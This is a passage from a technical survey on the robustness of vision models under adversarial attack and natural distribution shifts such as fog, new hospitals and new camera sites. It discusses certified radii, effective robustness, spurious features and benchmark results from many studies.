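Massena and colleagues certified a limit on the share of polyp pixels that a network could miss under attack in images from inside the bowel. The limit was 61% at radius 0.1 and 87% at radius 0.3. These guarantees are correct but not very reassuring. The true worst case may be much better, since the bound includes combinations of score changes that no real image could produce.

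Majority voting doesn't work for object detection, because the output is a list of boxes with numerical coordinates, and two noisy copies of the input may give boxes in slightly different places or even different numbers of boxes. Massena and colleagues point to earlier work that instead uses median smoothing, which matches up the boxes and takes the median of each coordinate over the noisy copies.

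By the argument about moving clouds, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ can't move the median outside the range between the $\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$ quantiles of the original outputs. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the left edge of a pedestrian's box varies by at most three pixels across the middle 38% of noisy copies, no attack of that size can move the median edge by more than three pixels.

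Massena and colleagues also cite work that applies interval bounds to the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. A planner could use either kind of result by treating the whole certified range as occupied, but a wide range might make it brake for a pedestrian who is safely on the pavement.

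## What do natural changes do to accuracy, and does training against attacks help?

Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so a change of weather, place or camera that makes a model less accurate also limits its certified accuracy. The loss can be large even without an attacker. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) cites a 40–45% drop in accuracy when models trained on ImageNet are given photographs of household objects taken in people's homes.

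### Measuring a natural shift

The most direct way to measure how natural changes affect accuracy is to collect a new test set. ImageNetV2 consists of new photographs collected by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set. ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects, varies the background, rotation and viewpoint, and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Researchers can also keep all the images from one hospital, or from certain wildlife camera sites, out of training and use them for testing. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) attributes shifts in medical imaging to differences in patients, imaging protocols and equipment. Models can also rely on marks specific to one hospital, and Moayeri and colleagues cite detectors of pneumonia and COVID-19 that did this and then generalised poorly to other hospitals.

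Simulating corruptions takes less work than collecting real examples. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds, including fog, blur and sensor noise, to the ordinary test images at five levels of severity. Researchers can then change one condition and hold everything else fixed, but a fog filter may leave out the wet lens and headlight glare that can come with real fog.

A network's accuracy at one severity of shift may not predict its accuracy at a slightly higher one. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained networks on handwritten digits with little or no noise, then tested them on noisier ones. The ordinary networks that did best with noise of standard deviation 0.32 averaged 97.4% accuracy there, but the same networks averaged 84.0% at 0.40 and 54.8% at 0.48. A sign reader that passes a test in light rain could therefore fail in slightly heavier rain.

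### Effective robustness

More accurate models usually do better on shifted images too, so a higher score under shift doesn't show that a training method has made a model more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two with a quantity they call effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

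Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ gives the $\mathrm{acc}_2$ that standard models with the same $\mathrm{acc}_1$ typically reach.

Suppose standard models that read speed-limit signs score 85% in a foreign country if their accuracy at home is 95%, and 76% if it is 90%. A new training method lowers one model's accuracy from 95% to 90% at home and from 85% to 80% abroad. Its effective robustness is $80-76=4$ percentage points, even though it now misreads more signs in both countries. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that the method causes, which here is $80-85=-5$ points. A useful method must have positive values for both measures.

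### A test of 204 models

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, which set the baseline $\beta$, and 86 that used methods meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation. Others were trained on much more data.

A model's accuracy on ordinary test images predicted its accuracy on shifted ones well. A straight line, fitted after stretching the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, explained nearly all the variation between standard models on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Very few of the methods for improving robustness raised a model's accuracy on shifted images above what the line predicted.

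The study also tested whether robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to natural ones. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to simulated corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and blur, was a better predictor than average robustness across all of them. But models trained on those corruptions gained little on the re-collected test sets, so the link wasn't clearly causal.

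More training data helped a bit, though not reliably. The best models trained on extra data had one or two points of effective robustness on the re-collected test sets, but the effective robustness of another, trained on 300 million images, was slightly negative. In the best case, extra data narrowed the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

Video was a partial exception. For each clip, Taori and colleagues took the frame that a model handled worst among about twenty that looked alike to people. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. This makes some sense, since neighbouring frames differ in small ways, as attacked images do from their originals. But adversarial training had lowered ordinary accuracy so much that a standard network still got more of the worst frames right, with relative robustness at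 −8.5 and −0.7 points for one common architecture.

Adversarial training succeeded more clearly on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained network with built-in denoising had 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 points of relative robustness there. So adversarial training can help with a natural shift, but a good score under attack is not evidence that the training will help.

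### Large pretrained models

These results predate the models that now dominate computer vision. CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million images to match pictures with their captions. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, looked for models with at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet that kept at least 90% of it under shift. Of more than two hundred, only three did so under natural shift, and all three had learned from images and text together. The largest CLIP model in the comparison kept 94% under natural shift but only 68% under artificial corruption. (The other two had no published corruption results.)

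It is hard to tell whether such models generalise better or have just seen more kinds of images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web-scale training collections already contain blurred, noisy and foggy pictures, so ImageNet-C is no longer much of a shift for a model trained on them. This may not matter for a sign reader in fog, because a model that can read signs there only because it has seen fog is still useful, but it does matter in conditions that nobody thought to include in the training data.

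To test those, they designed six distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or breaking it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of the images, and compared them with 19 people who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The models' scores varied far more than on older benchmarks, and the best models matched or beat the best people. This is progress, although the task had only 16 broad classes and the distortions were deliberately unlike anything on a road.

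In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked 231 pretrained vision transformers as they adapted to new tasks. Accuracy on unfamiliar styles of image, such as sketches, closely followed ordinary accuracy throughout, but accuracy under attack rose at first and then fell. On one set of photographs, accuracy under attack reached about 25% after 400 training steps and dropped to about 10% by the end, while ordinary accuracy climbed to around 90%. The attacker could change each pixel value by only one grey level.

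Models that answer questions about images are still sensitive to changes in the image or the wording. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) measured how often such changes altered a model's answer about a medical scan. On one type of magnetic resonance image, GPT-5.4 changed 12.5% to 28.4% of its answers, depending on the alteration, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 5.6% to 13.5%. Many of GPT-5.4's changes swapped left and right, which is a serious error in a diagnosis. A changed answer isn't always wrong, however, because the original may have been wrong. Both models also now have successors.

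Model size does not reliably predict robustness. In *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark of corrupted scientific images, the two most robust models had 8 billion and 72 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 did well on chemistry questions but was fragile when part of the image was missing.

### Degraded cameras and moved sensors

*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition on robot perception that drew 143 teams. In one track, vision-language models answered questions about driving scenes using camera images degraded by blur, occlusion or bad weather. The winner's final score was 61.0%, compared with 43.5% for the organisers' baseline model.

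The gain was uneven. In the second phase, the winner scored 100% on the corruption questions, which another winning team describes as corruption detection. On multiple-choice questions about what was in the scene, it scored 53.1%, below the baseline's 78.6%. Detecting that an image is degraded is useful because a car could then slow down, but it doesn't mean the model can tell what is in the image.

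In another track, detectors had to find objects in three dimensions using lidar sensors placed in positions they had not trained on. The winner raised mean average precision, the usual detection score, from the baseline's 0.605 to 0.784. But its average errors in an object's heading (about 76 degrees) and velocity (2.6 metres per second) were both worse than the baseline's. The runner-up scored slightly lower on detection, at 0.765, but its velocity error was only 0.58 metres per second. It might well be more useful for a planner that has to predict where a cyclist is going.

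In a third track, entrants transferred detectors from cars to drones and four-legged robots, using labelled data only from the cars. On the four-legged robots, the winner's average precision for detecting cars was 64.2% when a predicted box needed 50% overlap with the true one, and 25.4% when it needed 70%. These leaderboards compare systems only on shifted data, so they measure progress but not how much accuracy the shift removes.

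### Adversarial training and shortcuts

Adversarial training helps less than one might expect. Moayeri and colleagues argue that it can push a model towards less dependable patterns in the image, even though it trains the model against attacks that exploit fragile ones. They distinguish core features, which determine the correct answer, from spurious features, which only accompany it in the training data. For a model that reads speed limit signs, the digits are core, while a crash barrier in the background is spurious even if it usually appears with a limit of 120.

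Their argument starts from a linear model,

$$Y=\langle X,\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}\rangle+W,$$

where the inputs $X$ and the noise $W$ are Gaussian. The true weights $\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}$ are zero for every spurious feature, though these features are correlated with the core ones. Adversarial training chooses weights $\theta$ to minimise the squared error after the worst allowed attack. That error has a simple form:

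$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

The attacker can push the prediction further from the truth by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, so adversarial training penalises large weights. The norm $q$ depends on the attacker's norm $p$. The penalty uses the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights for an $\ell_2$ attacker, the sum of absolute weights for an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, and the largest absolute weight for an $\ell_1$ attacker, whose budget limits the total change across all inputs.

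In an extreme case, a spurious feature is an exact copy of a core feature in the training data. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or 0.5 on each, and make the same predictions. Splitting the weight cuts the attacker's effect from $\epsilon$ to $0.71\epsilon$ under $\ell_2$ and to $0.5\epsilon$ under $\ell_1$, because the attacker must divide a fixed budget between two features. Training against attacks therefore favors splitting the weight. But if the copy later stops matching the original, half of the prediction will depend on the spurious feature.

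Under $\ell_\infty$, splitting the weight between features doesn't help, since the attacker can change every feature by $\epsilon$ at once. A classifier can gain from using the spurious feature if that feature has a larger scale. If its scale is three times that of the core feature, a weight of one third on it alone is enough, and the attacker's effect falls to $\epsilon/3$.

Simulations with two core and three spurious features supported this. Models relied more on the spurious features as the attack budget grew under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, but under $\ell_\infty$ this happened only when the spurious features were scaled up. When Moayeri and colleagues disturbed the correlations, performance fell more for models that used every feature than for those restricted to the core features.

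The theory assumes a linear model, effectively unlimited data, and core and spurious features that are in separate inputs. Backgrounds fit the last assumption fairly well because they occupy different pixels from the object, but an object's colour does not fit it.

To see whether real networks behave the same way, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. Ten were trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and ten against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, at five strengths each. In one test, they cut objects out of photographs and pasted them on to backgrounds from the same class or chosen at random. The gap in accuracy between the two measures how much a network relies on the background. This gap was larger than for the ordinary networks in nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. Random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of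 the network with the strongest $\ell_2$ training by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart.

Another test used land birds and water birds on backgrounds that matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images. When the background didn't match, all the models trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and 60% of those trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks lost more accuracy than ordinary models. The adversarially trained models also lost more accuracy on ObjectNet than their lower accuracy on ordinary images would explain. The ObjectNet result is harder to interpret because that dataset also changes the angle of the object, whereas the tests with pasted backgrounds isolate the effect of the background quite well.

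Moayeri and colleagues also reversed the experiment by adding a colour tint that usually indicated the class to the training images. The stronger the link between tint and class, the better the network did under attack, as long as the test images kept the tint. Using a shortcut can therefore raise a model's score on a benchmark of attacked images from the training distribution.

### When training against attacks can help

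In the background tests, some $\ell_\infty$ models relied on backgrounds less than ordinary networks did. The 2022 theory explains why $\ell_\infty$ training might ignore a spurious feature, but not why it would reduce reliance on one. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers an explanation.

The analysis uses linear classifiers with two features. One feature always agrees with the label, and the other, the spurious feature, agrees with probability $\zeta$. Each feature's separability measures how far apart its two classes lie relative to the spread within them. The first classifier is trained on clean data and then used to perturb that data. A second classifier is trained on the perturbed data, and both are tested on data where the spurious feature is no longer informative.

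They agree with Moayeri and colleagues that $\ell_2$ perturbations generally do harm, and that $\ell_\infty$ perturbations do too when the spurious feature is both strongly correlated with the label and easier to separate than the core feature. But they differ in holding that $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can improve accuracy after the shift if the correlation is only moderate, or if the core feature is easier to separate, even when the correlation is very strong.

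A rough calculation shows why. Suppose both features have strength 2, but the core feature always points towards the correct label while the spurious one does so only 60% of the time. The spurious feature's average signal is then $0.6\times2-0.4\times2=0.4$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack shifts both features by the same amount, say 0.1. That removes 5% of the core signal but 25% of the spurious one, so the second classifier benefits more from relying on the core feature. An $\ell_2$ attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so it mostly affects the feature the classifier already relies on.

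All their experiments used synthetic data. They found similar patterns with standard adversarial training, which perturbs the data afresh at every step, but they still used linear classifiers. Nobody knows how to measure the separability of "digits" or "background" in photographs, so an engineer can't yet use the theory to predict whether adversarial training will help a particular camera. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) also reports a favourable result in audio.

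### Fine noise and fog

Besides shortcuts, gains can fail to carry over because different kinds of image change affect different frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and carry broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry edges, texture and grain. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so random noise, which is spread evenly over all frequencies, does most damage to fine detail. Fog and low contrast mainly alter the low frequencies.

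Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, argue that training with noise or attacks teaches a network to ignore fine detail and depend more on broad patterns. This protects it against noise but exposes it to fog. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent and averaged over five levels of severity, fit this account:

| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Low contrast | All 15 corruptions |
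|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 77.3 |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.7 | 92.3 | 79.1 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 82.9 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 78.3 | 88.4 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 86.1 |

Adversarial training raised the average by almost four points but nearly tripled the error rate in fog, from 10% to 27%. Averages can hide such losses. Moayeri and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-C fell only in proportion to ordinary accuracy, but they tested only the noise, blur and digital corruptions, not the weather ones. The row for Gaussian noise is also relevant because randomized smoothing originally relied on training with Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, that training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 45% to 70% but lowered it in fog from 57% to 47%.

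A more direct test added noise of a fixed $\ell_2$ size, confined to chosen frequencies. When the noise occupied only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either the network trained with noise or the one trained with attacks. At high frequencies, those two networks did far better than the ordinary one.

Yin and colleagues found that training on low-frequency noise reduced accuracy in fog, although it should have helped if frequency alone explained the effect. They used random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy fell from 74% to 46% in the thickest fog and from 96% to 91% in the thinnest. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not broad patterns, because broad patterns carry too much of the information it needs. The frequency account therefore predicts fairly well what noise training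 will damage, but it doesn't show how to improve accuracy in fog.

The last row of the table is more encouraging. AutoAugment trains on a mixture of varied image transformations, such as rotations and colour changes. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations so that it would not train on corruptions used in the test, and it still beat ordinary training on 14 of the 15 corruptions and on clean images. Mixing in easier examples may also reduce the accuracy lost through adversarial training. In *Generalist++* (2025), combining ordinary and $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training raised a large network's accuracy on severely corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 42.1% to 46.4%.

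Another approach trains the classifier on simulated weather. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes experiments on CURE-TSR, a collection of road-sign images with graded snow, rain and haze. A generative model first learns how weather changes a sign's appearance, using clear and mildly affected images, and the classifier then trains on the variations it produces. These classifiers handled severe weather better than the baselines. The method needs examples of each kind of weather beforehand, and it gives no proof of robustness.

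## Do certificates survive a change of conditions?

A certificate computed for a foggy photograph is still valid. The proofs behind smoothing and Lipschitz networks depend only on the model and the input image, not on the training data. So if a photograph of a sign in fog has a certified radius of 0.3, no attack smaller than 0.3 can change how the model classifies it.

But the reading may be wrong, in which case the certificate applies to the wrong speed limit. Or it may be right, but by a narrower vote, which gives a smaller radius. The average certified radius reflects both problems, because it equals the model's accuracy multiplied by the mean radius for the images it classifies correctly.

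Suppose a sign reader is right on 95% of clear images and 80% of foggy ones, and its correct answers have a mean certified radius of 0.6 on clear images and 0.4 on foggy ones. Counting wrong answers as zero, its average certified radius falls from 0.57 to 0.32, a loss of 44%. Averaging over only the correct answers would show a loss of only 33%.

### Certified radii in fog

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured this loss for smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. They compared three ways of training the base classifier: with Gaussian noise alone; with SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training; and with MACER, which adds a term that rewards a larger certified radius.

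All three used noise with $\sigma=0.25$ and 100,000 noisy copies per image, so no radius could exceed about 0.95. The team certified 500 images for each corruption and severity, and counted wrong answers as zero. These are some of the average certified radii, taken over all five severities:

| Test images | Plain noise training | SmoothAdv | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.519 | 0.539 |
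| Gaussian noise | 0.448 | 0.483 | 0.509 |
| Motion blur | 0.338 | 0.423 | 0.422 |
| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.451 | 0.477 |
| Snow | 0.394 | 0.418 | 0.443 |
| Frost | 0.347 | 0.361 | 0.381 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.222 | 0.232 |
| Low contrast | 0.137 | 0.175 | 0.185 |

Fog reduced the average certified radius by 57% to 59%, and low contrast reduced it by 66% to 70%. SmoothAdv and MACER kept their lead over plain noise training in every row, but fog reduced their average radius by about the same percentage as it did for plain noise training.

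Sun and colleagues grouped the corruptions by the frequencies they mainly affect. With plain noise training, the average certified radius fell by 6% on the high-frequency group (noise, pixelation and JPEG compression), 23% on the middle group (mostly blurs) and 35% on the low-frequency group (brightness, contrast and weather). The average loss for the low-frequency group reached 54% at the highest severity. Sun and colleagues give an overall range of 35% to 75% for losses on low-frequency corruptions.

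To test the role of frequency more cleanly, they then added a single wave pattern with an $\ell_2$ size of 4 to each image, and repeated this for every frequency the image can hold. All three classifiers kept large certified radii at high frequencies, but their average radius was always below 0.3 at low and middle frequencies. A change of size 4 is far outside any ball these models can certify, so these results don't contradict the certificates for the clean images.

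Results were much worse on larger photographs. On ImageNet, with $\sigma=0.5$ and plain noise training, the average radius fell by 57% across all corruptions, from 0.600 to 0.256. In fog it was 0.013, even with the lightest fog included in the average. The average radius can't be less than $r$ times the certified accuracy at radius $r$, so the model certified at most 2.6% of the foggy images at radius 0.5.

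### Why fog does so much damage

Some of this loss would occur even if the classifier understood fog perfectly. Fog that replaces a share $t$ of the light with grey $g$ turns an image $x$ into $x'=(1-t)x+tg$. Smoothing then adds noise $\eta$. Suppose the classifier knows $t$ and $g$ exactly, and undoes the fog before it classifies:

$$\frac{x'+\eta-tg}{1-t}=x+\frac{\eta}{1-t}.$$

Undoing the fog recovers the clear image but amplifies the noise, and would amplify an attack in the same way. If fog replaces half the light, smoothing the foggy image with $\sigma=0.5$ and then undoing the fog gives exactly the same votes as smoothing the clear image with $\sigma=1$. The foggy image's certified radius is therefore half the clear image's radius at $\sigma=1$.

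The fixed-noise ImageNet results in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* suggest that, in fog that replaces half the light, the classifier with $\sigma=0.5$ and perfect fog removal would certify 24% of images at radius 1, which is at most half as many as in clear weather.

This helps explain why fog and low contrast are the two worst corruptions, since both shrink the differences between pixels. Brightening mostly raises pixel values together, and it reduced the average radius by only 5% to 13% even though it belongs to the same frequency group.

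It also weakens one of Sun and colleagues' arguments. They blame the certification method rather than the difficulty of the images, because networks built to handle corruptions still classify the foggy images accurately. But a classifier can stay accurate in fog while its radius shrinks, so high accuracy doesn't show that large radii were available.

Lost contrast can't be the whole explanation, though. In the wave test, every pattern had the same size and none reduced the picture's contrast, yet the low-frequency ones still did more damage. This fits a 2019 finding by Yin and colleagues that training with noise makes a network depend on broad patterns, which fog disturbs.

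### How much can training repair?

Sun and colleagues designed an augmentation method, FourierMix, to correct this bias. Where Gaussian noise mainly disturbs fine detail, FourierMix disturbs every frequency in proportion to its strength in the image:

1. Split the training image into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position).
2. Multiply each amplitude by a random factor, for example between 0.8 and 1.2.
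3. Shift each phase by a small random amount. The shifts are limited because phase carries most of an image's meaning.
4. Rebuild the image and blend it with a randomly rotated, stretched or shifted copy of the original.
5. Make several such blends, and mix them with each other and with the original.

They paired this with a consistency penalty, which trains the network to give the same answer on different noisy copies of an image and on its different augmented versions. The results on CIFAR-10 show what each part contributed (again as average certified radius):

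| Training | Clean | High frequency | Middle | Low | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 0.187 |
| Noise and AutoAugment | 0.411 | 0.431 | 0.364 | 0.312 | 0.201 |
| Noise and FourierMix | 0.455 | 0.453 | 0.386 | 0.326 | 0.220 |
| Noise and a consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.346 | 0.235 |
| Noise, FourierMix and the full penalty | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 | 0.275 |

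The full method raised the average radius in fog by 47%, but much of that gain came from the consistency penalty, which does not specifically target fog. The gap in average radius between clean and foggy images barely narrowed, from 0.274 with noise alone to 0.260 with the full method. FourierMix enlarged the radii nearly everywhere, but fog still cut them by about half.

On ImageNet, FourierMix itself added even less. Noise with a consistency penalty gave an average radius of 0.395 across all corruptions, and adding FourierMix raised it to 0.399. FourierMix tripled the average radius in fog, from 0.013 to 0.041, but so did AugMix, an older augmentation method. An average radius of 0.041 still means that the model certified at most 8% of foggy images at radius 0.5.

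AutoAugment, which worked well for ordinary accuracy in fog, barely helped here. It lowered the clean radius, and on a second set of ten unfamiliar corruptions it did slightly worse than noise alone (0.304 against 0.314). Sun and colleagues suspect that it looked good on CIFAR-10-C because its operations resemble the corruptions there.

The team also tried adapting the network to new conditions, such as fog, with two standard methods that adjust its internal settings using unlabelled images from those conditions. The smoothing theorem needs a base classifier that stays fixed during the vote, so they adapted the network once, on 500 images, and then froze it. The average radius across all corruptions fell slightly, from 0.363 to about 0.356. They think 500 images were too few and that the network became biased towards them.

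In *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) vary the robustness required for each image during training. If the network classifies only some noisy copies of an image correctly, their method trains on the easier copies and ignores the rest. If it classifies all of them correctly, the method searches for harder noise. They report larger certified radii on ordinary images and better robustness to common corruptions than other training methods for smoothing. This makes sense if forcing a network to be stable on images it can barely recognise reduces its accuracy elsewhere.

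### New styles and a new hospital

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. The PACS dataset contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained smoothed classifiers on three of these styles and certified them on the fourth. The average certified radius for pixel changes fell by only about 6% on the unseen style, averaged over the four choices of unseen style. A larger transformer had larger radii on unseen styles than the standard network.

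They then trained models to find tumours in tissue images from four hospitals, and certified them on images from a fifth hospital. Certified accuracy dropped four times as much as it had on PACS. If both comparisons use the same measure, that is a loss of about a quarter.

Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly, from 97.5% at the familiar hospitals to 93.6% at the new one for a model with standard training. This suggests that the certified models mostly still predicted the right label at the new hospital, but by a smaller margin. A hospital that checked only accuracy before adopting such a system could miss most of the loss of certified robustness.

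Alhamoud and colleagues found that the Fréchet inception distance did not predict the loss. This standard measure of how different two sets of images are compares the features a trained network extracts from them. Photographs were furthest from the other three styles, at 34.3, but had the best results. When the team certified against small shifts in position, the average radius was even larger on the unseen photographs than on the styles used in training.

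Pretraining may explain this. In the paper's attack experiments, the networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. If the certified models did too, photographs weren't really new to them. The distance between the test images and the last training set reflects little of what the network learned earlier.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies may count errors differently, which could partly explain why one found a loss of 6% on a new style and another found a loss of 57% in fog. Alhamoud and colleagues report the average certified radius "of correctly classified samples", which could mean either that they left out misclassified samples or that they gave them a radius of zero, as is usual.

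Their accuracy figures support the first reading. With noise of 0.25 added to the images, networks trained on noisy images classified 91.4% correctly in familiar styles and 75.1% in an unseen one, a relative fall of 18%. If errors counted as zero, the average radius should have fallen by about as much, unless the radii grew for the images still classified correctly.

If they did leave errors out, we can estimate the loss on the usual measure. Accuracy fell to 82% of its old level and radii to 94% of theirs. Multiplying the two gives 77%, a loss of about 23%. The estimate is rough because it combines accuracy at one noise level with radii from several. For comparison, Sun and colleagues found an average loss of 21% across all 15 corruptions with plain noise training on CIFAR-10. By this estimate, an unseen style does about as much damage as an average corruption, and fog does much more than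 either.

Certified accuracy also depends on the noise level $\sigma$. Alhamoud and colleagues plot the best certified accuracy at each radius over several values of $\sigma$, which a system with one fixed value couldn't match. The problem is worse under shift, because choosing the best value for an unseen style requires labelled images in that style.

The PACS models were also trained on three styles at once, which may have made them rely less on texture and colour, while the CIFAR-10 models were trained on a single source. The kind of shift matters for smoothing too. Cartoons and sketches usually have strong contrast, so the added noise obscures them less than it obscures a foggy photograph. None of the experiments separates these causes, which would require, for instance, certifying the PACS models in fog.

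### Attacks without certificates

Measuring accuracy under a known attack is much cheaper than certifying, so there is far more evidence about uncertified models. Alhamoud and colleagues trained networks adversarially on several sources and attacked them on an unseen one. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. The last column of this table divides accuracy under attack by ordinary accuracy, which gives the share of correct predictions that survived:

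| Test of an unseen source | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct predictions that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (styles) | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% | 82% → 75% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 72.0% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 34.0% | 73% → 65% |
| VLCS (photo collections) | 79.7% → 69.2% | 58.8% → 47.1% | 74% → 68% |
| CAMELYON17 (hospitals) | 95.3% → 91.4% | 83.3% → 61.0% | 87% → 67% |
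| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% | 74% → 14% |

On PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, most of the drop came from mistakes the model made without any attack. Its correct predictions were nearly as hard to overturn as before. At the new hospital, the model made few new mistakes, but an attack could overturn many more of its predictions. On wildlife camera images from unseen sites, the model recognised barely a quarter of the animals, and six out of seven of those correct predictions failed under attack.

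Wildlife cameras stay in one place, so each site has its own background. Adversarial training can make a model rely more on backgrounds, as the last section described. At unseen sites, without an attack, the network with standard training scored 44.1%, compared with 27.5% for the adversarially trained one.

TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training, raised accuracy under attack on the unseen source in all five tests, but at the wildlife sites it rose only from 4.0% to 5.5%. Results for a fixed roadside camera moved to a new junction might well be closer to those for the wildlife cameras than to those for PACS.

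In *OODRobustBench*, the largest study of this question, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 models on both ordinary and shifted images. Nearly all the models had been trained to resist attack, and each had learned from a single source, unlike those in Alhamoud and colleagues' tests. The shifts were the 15 standard corruptions and four sets of natural images for each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

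Under these shifts, accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 20 points for those trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, and 27 points on ImageNet. For the first group, it fell by 30 points under fog and 32 under low contrast. Fog and low contrast, the corruptions that reduce certified radii most, are therefore also among the worst for models that don't use smoothing. Lost contrast would also explain this, since an attack of fixed size is larger relative to a fainter image.

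Li and colleagues conclude that more robust models lose more robustness under shift. This is true in percentage points. Shift reduced accuracy under attack by 26 points for the best CIFAR-10 model in their ranking (from 70.7% to 44.4%) and by 18 points for one of the weakest (from 43.3% to 25.3%). But the better model kept a larger share of its accuracy under attack (63%, compared with 58%), and an engineer would still choose it.

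For most shifts, a model's accuracy under attack on ordinary images was a very good linear predictor of its accuracy under attack on shifted images. For a model with perfect accuracy under attack on ordinary images, the fitted lines predicted 66% to 71% under shift on CIFAR-10, but only 43% on ImageNet. The line for ImageNet fog was almost flat, with a ten-point gain on ordinary images under attack corresponding to a gain of about one point in fog.

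Extending the line so far beyond the models used to fit it is risky, particularly since the fit was poorest for fog, contrast and noise, and the best models deviated from it most. The slope is stronger evidence than the extrapolated ceiling because it describes the hundreds of models that exist. Across those models, large gains on the standard attack benchmark have come with only small gains in fog.

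Methods designed for shift did no better against attacks. CARD-Deck, then the top method on a public ranking for corrupted images, correctly classified 83.5% of shifted CIFAR-10 images without an attack but only 0.5% under attack. Li and colleagues also tested a method that combines adversarial training against several attacks with a technique for generalising across domains. It scored 26.2% on shifted images under attack, compared with 30.2% for ordinary adversarial training on the same type of network.

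Extra training data (real or synthetic), larger models and newer designs all raised accuracy under attack on shifted images. A few variants of adversarial training also did better than the line predicted, mostly against attacks not used in training.

On two of the shifts, the team measured how often pairs of models agreed about attacked images, which requires no labels. Agreement on ordinary images predicted agreement on shifted ones almost perfectly. An operator might therefore be able to estimate how much robustness a fleet has lost in a new city before anyone labels the pictures. However, the team tested this only on a re-collected test set and one kind of noise, not on fog.

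### Certified mistakes

The certified models in the 2021 and 2022 studies are weak by current standards. Diffusion denoisers and large pretrained classifiers might handle shifted images better. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) provides some evidence on this, from a system that tries the highest noise level first and moves to a lower one whenever the vote is too close.

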